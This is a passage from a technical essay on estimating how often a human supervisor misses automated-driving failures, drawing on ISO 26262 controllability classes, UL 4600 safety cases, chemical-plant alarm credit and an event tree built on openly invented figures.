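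No responsible company would run that experiment with a vehicle that fails every 10,000 miles. Companies remove the monitor when they think the automation has become good enough, and they begin where driving is easiest. In March 2026, according to Electrek, Tesla had about 35 cars in Austin and was running one without a monitor, in a small part of the service area. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) describes two incidents between mid-June and mid-July, in both of which another driver hit a stationary car that had no monitor. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) says that by November, Tesla's Cybercabs had been in eight crashes in the two months since that fully autonomous service began. The difference between these records and the earlier ones cannot be attributed to the monitors, because the cars, streets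 and software also differed.

### How many failures are enough?

Suppose a developer solves all these problems and can tell, for every automation failure, whether the supervisor caught it. If the supervisor catches n failures in a row, the largest c that the record leaves open at 95 percent confidence is the value at which such a run would have a 5 percent chance:

(1 − c)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n, so with 300 failures and no misses, c is below about 1 percent. The table shows what this requires for the invented vehicle and for one whose automation is ten times better.

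| Failures, none missed | c is below | Miles at one failure per 10,000 | Miles at one failure per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1 million | 10 million |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3 million | 30 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 million | 300 million |

At an average of 25 miles an hour, the hypothetical vehicle would have to drive for 120,000 hours to have 300 failures, which is a year's work for 60 safety drivers. The software would change many times in that time, so the early failures might be weak evidence about the latest version.

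The calculation also assumes that the supervisor catches all 300 failures. A single miss raises the limit to about 1.6 percent, and the developer would need around 470 failures with only one miss to bring it back to 1 percent. A supervisor who really misses 1 failure in 10 would miss about 30 of the 300, resulting in about 30 crashes. The developer would then have a useful estimate of c, between roughly 7 and 14 percent.

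The formula treats the failures as independent trials with the same c. If three exceptionally careful people caught all 300, we would learn a lot about those three but little about the next person hired. The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' experiment, because its 218 analyzed events came from only 48 drivers.

Staging failures avoids the need for crashes and high mileage, but the test again depends on surprising the driver. A company with 60 safety drivers can properly surprise each of them only about once. Even if all 60 caught the failure, c could still be nearly 5 percent.

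## How should a safety case credit the supervisor?

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) breaks such an argument into claims, evidence, and reasons why the evidence supports the claims. For a supervised vehicle, one claim has to be that the supervisor will catch some share, 1 − c, of the automation's failures. Crediting the supervisor means assigning a value to that share. Engineers already credit people in safety analyses of ordinary cars and chemical plants.

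### Controllability in ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard a malfunction could cause on three scales. Severity runs from S0 to S3. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability is the chance that the driver, or someone else involved, can still avoid the harm. ISO (2018) gives it four classes. C0 covers events that routine driving can deal with, and the other three have numerical thresholds:

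| Class | Drivers who avoid harm | Implied miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | More than 99% | Below 0.01 |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | Above 0.1 |

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the electronics. ASIL D is the strictest and ASIL A the least strict. Adding the three class numbers gives the same result as ISO's table. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, and 7 means A, while for anything lower ordinary quality management is enough. A steering fault that could kill someone (S3) in everyday driving (E4) therefore calls for ASIL D if drivers can seldom control it (C3), ASIL C if it is in class C2, and ASIL B if it is in class C1.

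Adding class numbers roughly multiplies probabilities, because each step in exposure or controllability represents a factor of about ten. Moving a hazard from C3 to C2 in effect multiplies its risk by a driver's miss rate of about one-tenth, so the electronics can be developed one level less rigorously. This credits the driver by reducing the required development effort, not by setting a failure rate. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* contrasts this approach with the strict dependability targets of IEC 61508.

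The invented supervisor's stand-alone miss probability of 0.1 is on the boundary between C2 and C3. Even low dependence raises c to 0.145 and puts the supervisor in C3, which allows no reduction for the driver.

The evidence for a controllability class can be thin. ISO accepts 20 successes in 20 trials as adequate support for C2, while noting that this demonstrates only 85 percent controllability at 95 percent confidence. At the same confidence, demonstrating 90 percent would take 29 successes in a row, and 99 percent would take 299. ISO concedes that a test for C1 may not be feasible and allows expert judgment instead, so the class that gives the most credit can have the weakest evidence. However, engineers must choose the more cautious class when in reasonable doubt, and must later validate their assumptions about the driver.

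Those assumptions include a driver who is licensed, is not tired and obeys the law. Under ISO, equipment such as electronic stability control can count toward controllability only if engineers show that it is available and independent of the system they are analyzing. The driver's rating includes no such demonstration, although ISO does assign C3 to a highly automated function whose driver is not in the loop.

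### Why the credit works in ordinary cars

The case for controllability is strongest for faults that a driver feels and corrects by reflex. Ellims and Monkhouse (2018), in *Agonising Over ASILS*, studied cars with an electric motor inside each wheel. If one motor delivers the wrong torque, the car starts to turn by itself, much as it does in a gust of wind. They injected such faults into a moving car and estimated the driver's reaction time in 89 runs. Most reactions took less than half a second. In one run, the steering began to change about 0.2 seconds after the fault, and the correction was complete by about 0.5 seconds. Larger faults did not noticeably slow the response.

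This comes close to measuring c, because the researchers observed drivers responding to the actual failure. The drivers may have expected faults, but expectation probably matters less for a reflex than for a decision. They also had their hands on the wheel and were already steering, so the fault disturbed their steering directly.

Designers make the driver's task easier by limiting the size of the fault. In Monkhouse's engine-control example, the car's acceleration must not exceed what the driver has asked for by more than 1.5 meters per second squared for longer than a second. A monitoring program compares the engine's output with the accelerator pedal's position and cuts power if the two disagree. Finding out what drivers can handle and keeping failures within that limit makes a much stronger argument than assuming that drivers will cope with any failure.

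Ellims and Monkhouse are less confident about emergencies. Braking reaction times range from 0.32 seconds to more than 4 seconds, and some drivers press too gently or even release the pedal. People react quickly to brake lights because they have seen them thousands of times, but they seldom practice emergencies. When one of the researchers first saw a car signal an emergency stop with flashing amber lamps, they took at least a second to understand it. Their favorable evidence therefore covers familiar disturbances, not a car steering smoothly toward a barrier.

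### The objection for shared control

Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, argue that crediting the driver assumes the driver is in the control loop and therefore aware of the situation. They tested this assumption on three features that take over progressively more of the driving. For each driving task, they asked who performs it, who monitors it, and who could recognize danger and act.

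The assumption mostly holds for adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance. If another car cuts in and brakes, the system may respond late or be unable to brake hard enough. But the driver is still steering, and will often notice the other car drifting over and cancel the system before that car enters the lane.

Lane centering gives the driver a new task, judging when the automation is fit to use. For instance, packed snow can block a radar sensor, and the driver has to realize that the system is impaired before it does something dangerous. Monkhouse's 2020 University of York post, *Controllability in a highly automated driving context*, adds the examples of graffiti on road signs and radar reflections from roadside structures, neither of which would trouble a human driver much.

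Their last example is a traffic-jam system that steers, accelerates and brakes in congestion at up to about 40 miles an hour. It affects 8 of the 26 groups of driving tasks they considered, enough for drivers to take themselves out of the loop. Drivers who have to resume steering tend to respond late, and may steer too far or erratically. Drivers also need to know what their particular car can do. Monkhouse and colleagues found that Audi offered traffic-jam assistance on two models, only one of which could follow a line of cars around a stranded vehicle. A driver who switched between them could easily expect the wrong behavior. Bloomfield and colleagues raise the same concern about rented and borrowed cars, where people may fall back on habits from their usual car.

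This desk exercise covered three systems and produced no miss rates, so it shows where the assumption behind the credit fails but not how much credit remains. The rating for an ordinary driver does not apply to a supervisor, but an analyst should not conclude from this that a supervisor is worth nothing.

Two engineering habits also fail. Car makers often respond to a detected fault by switching off the faulty function, which is safe if someone is already driving but less safe if the function was steering while the driver watched. They also define many faults relative to what the driver wants, as in the acceleration limit above. When the automation chooses the speed, there is no pedal position to compare with, so engineers have to specify something visible from outside the car, such as a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead.

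The problem can also arise when engineers reuse a part developed for another car. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) warns against relying on a component's conformance to ISO 26262 when autonomy has changed the assumptions behind its rating. Suppose a supplier built a brake unit to ASIL B because ordinary drivers could control its failures. If supervisors could not control them, the same hazard might call for ASIL D, and examining the unit alone would not reveal the shortfall.

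*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety agency, applies ISO 26262 to a generic lane-centering system. The researchers considered several levels of automation when assessing risk, and wrote separate requirements for the sensors that check whether the driver is paying attention.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current in December 2026. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would not appear before 2027, and ISO's draft of Part 8 reached the voting stage in October 2026. *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists Part 3 as a working draft under a new title. Part 3 contains the controllability classes, so their thresholds could still change.

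### Alarms in chemical plants

Chemical plants and refineries give people credit on stricter terms. One method they use is layer of protection analysis, which Monkhouse lists among the IEC 61508 methods for setting integrity requirements. An engineer multiplies the frequency of a fault by the failure probability of each independent layer that could stop the fault from causing harm.

An operator who responds to an alarm can be one of those layers. By convention, engineers assume that the operator fails at least 1 time in 10, so they credit the response with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten. The operator must have a clear instruction and enough time to act, usually minutes. The alarm must also be independent of the equipment that failed. If a level sensor sticks and a tank begins to overfill, a high-level alarm wired to the same sensor will not sound, so the operator's response gets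 no credit.

A supervised vehicle does poorly under this rule. A silent failure triggers no alarm, and the failed software often controls the alarm. Even with an independent alarm, the supervisor would have only seconds to act. A strict reading would therefore give the supervisor no credit, which amounts to assuming complete dependence. That estimate is too pessimistic, because drivers do catch silent failures, as most drivers on the Volvo test track did. But the independence condition is still useful for vehicles, because it makes engineers trace the source of a warning before relying on it.

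### What UL 4600 and test-driver guidance add

ISO's classes and the alarm rule both produce a figure before the system goes into service. Wagner and Carlan's framework, which they designed to comply with UL 4600, also covers whether the claims remain true afterward. In addition to the evidence supporting each claim, they attach safety performance indicators to detect when the claim might be false. Lagging indicators, such as crashes and near misses, measure harm directly but accumulate slowly. Leading indicators, such as a perception system's failure rate, are available earlier. If an indicator shows that a claim no longer holds, the company may have to ground its fleet while it finds out why.

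The framework is for vehicles that drive without human intervention, but its method suits a supervisor well because c can drift. Missed failures are the obvious lagging indicator, but waiting for many of them would be unsafe. Leading indicators could include the share of automation failures that came with a timely warning, response times to staged failures, and breaches of the phone policy. The first is especially useful because every automation failure provides data for it, including those the supervisor caught.

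The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's recommendations for test operators on experience, drug testing and closed-course practice help justify assuming that the driver is fit and trained. They do not establish a miss rate, because a driver can meet all of them and still become complacent when the car drives well. Koopman and Osyk's safety argument partly fills this gap by also requiring that any failures be ones a person can realistically supervise.

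### An event tree for the invented vehicle

An event tree has the same branching structure as an event sequence diagram. For the invented vehicle, it starts with an automation failure. It then branches on whether the supervisor gets a warning in time, whether a silent failure is visible early enough to do something about it, and finally whether the supervisor intervenes correctly. All the figures in this table are invented, like the vehicle:

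| Automation failure | Share of failures | Miss probability | Failures in a million miles | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerted in time | 60% | 0.05 | 60 | 3 |
| Silent but visible | 30% | 0.3 | 30 | 9 |
| Silent, with almost no time or visibility | 10% | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| All | 100% | 0.21 | 100 | 21 |

The conditional miss probability is the average over the branches, weighted by their share of failures:

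c = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.21

This is about twice the stand-alone figure of 0.1, and gives one unprotected failure about every 48,000 miles instead of every 100,000. It is slightly below THERP's level for moderate dependence and corresponds to a beta factor of 12 percent.

A supervisor can miss a larger share of failures on the road than on the closed course without performing any worse at handling each type. If 80 percent of the staged hazards came with a warning and the other 20 percent were silent but visible, with miss rates of 0.05 and 0.3, the supervisor would miss 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1 of them. The increase to 0.21 on the road would then come entirely from the different mix of failures, which includes nearly hopeless ones that instructors would not reasonably stage.

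The 40 failures without a timely warning lead to 18 of the 21 misses, or about 86 percent. Training that made the supervisor perfect at responding to alerts would therefore lower c only to 0.18. Suppose the developer instead finds a way to give timely warnings for half of the silent but visible failures. Then 75 failures are alerted and 15 are silent but visible, and

c = 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17

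The improvement is modest because the warnings don't help with failures that leave the supervisor almost no time or visibility. Those failures alone contribute 0.09 to c, so better alertness or warnings for other failures cannot bring c below 0.09.

An engineer could also apply the chemical plant's rule branch by branch. If the warnings were independent of the automation and a few seconds counted as enough time, the engineer would credit the supervisor with catching 54 of the 60 alerted failures and none of the others, and c would be 0.46. If the warnings came from the software that had failed, c would be 1.

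Dividing failures into finer branches carries a risk that ISO recognizes in its own method. A very detailed list of driving situations can make each one look rare, which lowers its exposure class and the resulting ASIL. Ellims and Monkhouse call this "salami slicing." An event tree is less vulnerable because the analyst adds up the misses from all the branches, so dividing a branch in two does not change the total. The analyst can still understate the total by giving a new branch a low miss probability without evidence.

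### Reporting a range

A single value of 0.21 looks more certain than it is. The range below comes from varying all the shares and miss probabilities together, again with invented values:

| Case | Alerted in time | Silent but visible | Almost no time or visibility | c | Miles between unprotected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 70%, misses 0.03 | 22%, misses 0.2 | 8%, misses 0.8 | 0.13 | 78,000 |
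| Central | 60%, misses 0.05 | 30%, misses 0.3 | 10%, misses 0.9 | 0.21 | 48,000 |
| Unfavorable | 40%, misses 0.1 | 40%, misses 0.5 | 20%, misses 1 | 0.44 | 23,000 |
| Complete dependence | Misses all | Misses all | Misses all | 1 | 10,000 |

The table should include the figure for complete dependence because it is the only one that can be calculated without evidence about the supervisor. If the vehicle would be acceptable even under complete dependence, the safety case does not rely on the supervisor, and disputes about c matter much less. The figure is an upper bound on missed failures but not quite on crashes, because it leaves out crashes caused by the supervisor intervening wrongly.

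Most prototype developers will need some credit for the supervisor. Suppose the developer of the invented vehicle will tolerate at most 30 unprotected failures per million test miles. The central estimate of 21 meets this limit but the unfavorable estimate of 44 does not, so the developer needs better evidence. The tree helps show which evidence is worth collecting.

Testing the nearly hopeless failures would achieve little, because assuming that the supervisor misses all 10 of them raises the total only from 21 to 22. The silent but visible failures matter more. If the developer staged one for each of 30 unsuspecting drivers and 9 missed it, the 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of missing such a failure would run from about 15 to 49 percent. With the other branches held fixed and all the nearly hopeless failures missed, this gives between 17 and 28 misses in a million miles,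 so an experiment with 30 people could bring the estimate under the limit.

That conclusion also depends on the shares, which have to come from real failures rather than a test plan. If 60 of 100 failures came with a timely warning, the true share could still be 50 or 70 percent. If it were 50 percent and the other ten failures were silent but visible, the supervisor would miss two or three more, raising the upper end to slightly above 30.

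The shares also change with the software, and c changes with them. If an update fixed 40 of the 60 alerted failures, which are the easiest to find, c would rise from 0.21 to 0.32. A developer who tracked the share of failures with a timely warning would see it fall from 60 to 33 percent and have reason to recalculate c.

### Measures that reduce dependence

Each measure below weakens at least one of the five links between the automation's failure and the supervisor's, but can also introduce a new factor that both channels share.

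| Measure | Link it mainly weakens | New shared cause it may bring |
|---|---|---|
| Warning system with its own sensors | Missing warnings | Shared power or wiring; a supervisor who takes silence to mean safety |
| Attention monitoring | Declining attention | Glare that affects the cabin camera, the road cameras and the person |
| Second operator | Lost protections, and declining attention | Two people who have learned to trust the same vehicle |
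| Staged failures in training | Declining attention | Engineers' blind spots, which shape both the software and the lessons |
| Lower speed | Too little time | Longer waits between failures, which leave more time for boredom |

A separate warning system is the most direct way to move failures out of the silent branches. It should use different sensors and software from the automation, since a second program that reads the same camera image can miss the same pedestrian. Adding radar would also reduce the number of scenes that defeat both channels. Engineers still have to check for less obvious connections, such as a shared power supply.

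It is harder to account for how the supervisor adapts. Bloomfield and colleagues describe risk compensation, in which people take more chances because they have a safety technology. In the example above, warnings for half of the silent but visible failures lowered c from 0.21 to 0.17. If supervisors came to rely on the warnings, and their probability of missing each of the remaining 15 such failures rose from 0.3 to 0.55, the entire benefit would disappear. A sensitive warning system may also produce frequent false alarms, which people learn to ignore or, worse, act on dangerously, for example by braking in front of a truck. A trial should therefore include both failures that the new system detects and failures that it does not.

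**Attention monitoring** can prevent only misses caused by inattention. Suppose 4 of the 9 misses among silent but visible failures happen because the supervisor is looking away, and a cabin camera prevents 3 of those 4. Then c falls from 0.21 to 0.18. The crashes on the Volvo test track suggest that neither a cabin camera nor a steering-wheel sensor detects misplaced trust.

The vehicle's response to inattention also matters. The lane-centering system that Monkhouse and colleagues considered warns a driver who lets go of the wheel, then eventually switches off, leaving the steering to someone who has just shown they are not ready for it. Slowing down or stopping somewhere safe would avoid this, provided the automation needed to do so still works.

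A second operator without controls has to see the danger, speak, and wait for the driver to understand and act. If this adds one second to the response, the second operator can help with a problem that develops over five seconds but is nearly useless for one that develops over two. A brake pedal or stop button would remove the delay, but it would also mean that another person could intervene wrongly.

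The colleague also has to be free to watch the road, so a developer who wants to count them as protection should leave the note-taking to a recorder.

Staged failures expose supervisors to failures more often. They can also teach supervisors to recognize silent failures, which matters because only 3 of the 21 misses involved alerted failures. Instructors should vary the type, place and timing, or supervisors will learn to recognize the exercise. They should also include failures such as false braking, which call for an unusual response.

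Even good training misses some of the same failures as the software. Engineers can stage only the failures they have thought of, and those are the ones they are most likely to have fixed. The failures that remain on the road are then ones the software can't handle and the supervisor hasn't practiced. Developers can reduce this overlap by taking exercises from other companies' crash reports, or by asking people outside the software team to devise them. They should keep training exercises separate from the tests that estimate c, because those tests depend on the supervisor not expecting the failure.

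Lowering the speed gives the supervisor disproportionately more time to react, because stopping distance shrinks with the square of speed. Suppose a hazard becomes visible 150 feet ahead and the car brakes at about 70 percent of the acceleration of gravity. At 45 miles an hour, the car needs 97 feet to stop, which leaves 53 feet, or 0.8 seconds, to react. At 25 miles an hour, it needs 30 feet, which leaves 3.3 seconds, about four times as long.

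Slower driving is also the only measure in the table that helps much with the nearly hopeless failures. If it turned half of them into ordinary visible ones, the supervisor would miss 18 failures instead of 21. Crashes at the lower speed would also usually do less harm. But if the automation still failed once in 10,000 miles, the supervisor's average wait for a failure would rise from 400 hours at an average of 25 miles an hour to 667 hours at 15. Other drivers are also more likely to overtake a slow vehicle on a fast road, which may create scenes that are hard for both channels.

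The measures overlap when they address the same failures. If attention monitoring alone prevents a third of the misses among silent but visible failures, the result is 3 fewer misses per million miles. Once the separate warning system has halved the number of those failures, monitoring prevents only 1.5. Lower speed and the warning system overlap less because they mostly help with different failures, and using both would reduce the misses from 21 to about 14. Even then, the supervisor would catch only 86 percent of failures and remain in class C3.

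Getting below 0.1 would require far fewer of the failures that leave the supervisor almost no time or visibility. The supervisor can do little about these failures, but the developer can fix them in the software or keep the vehicle away from the places where they happen. Removing all 10 would cut the misses from 21 to 12 per million miles, a larger reduction than any of the five measures achieves in these examples.
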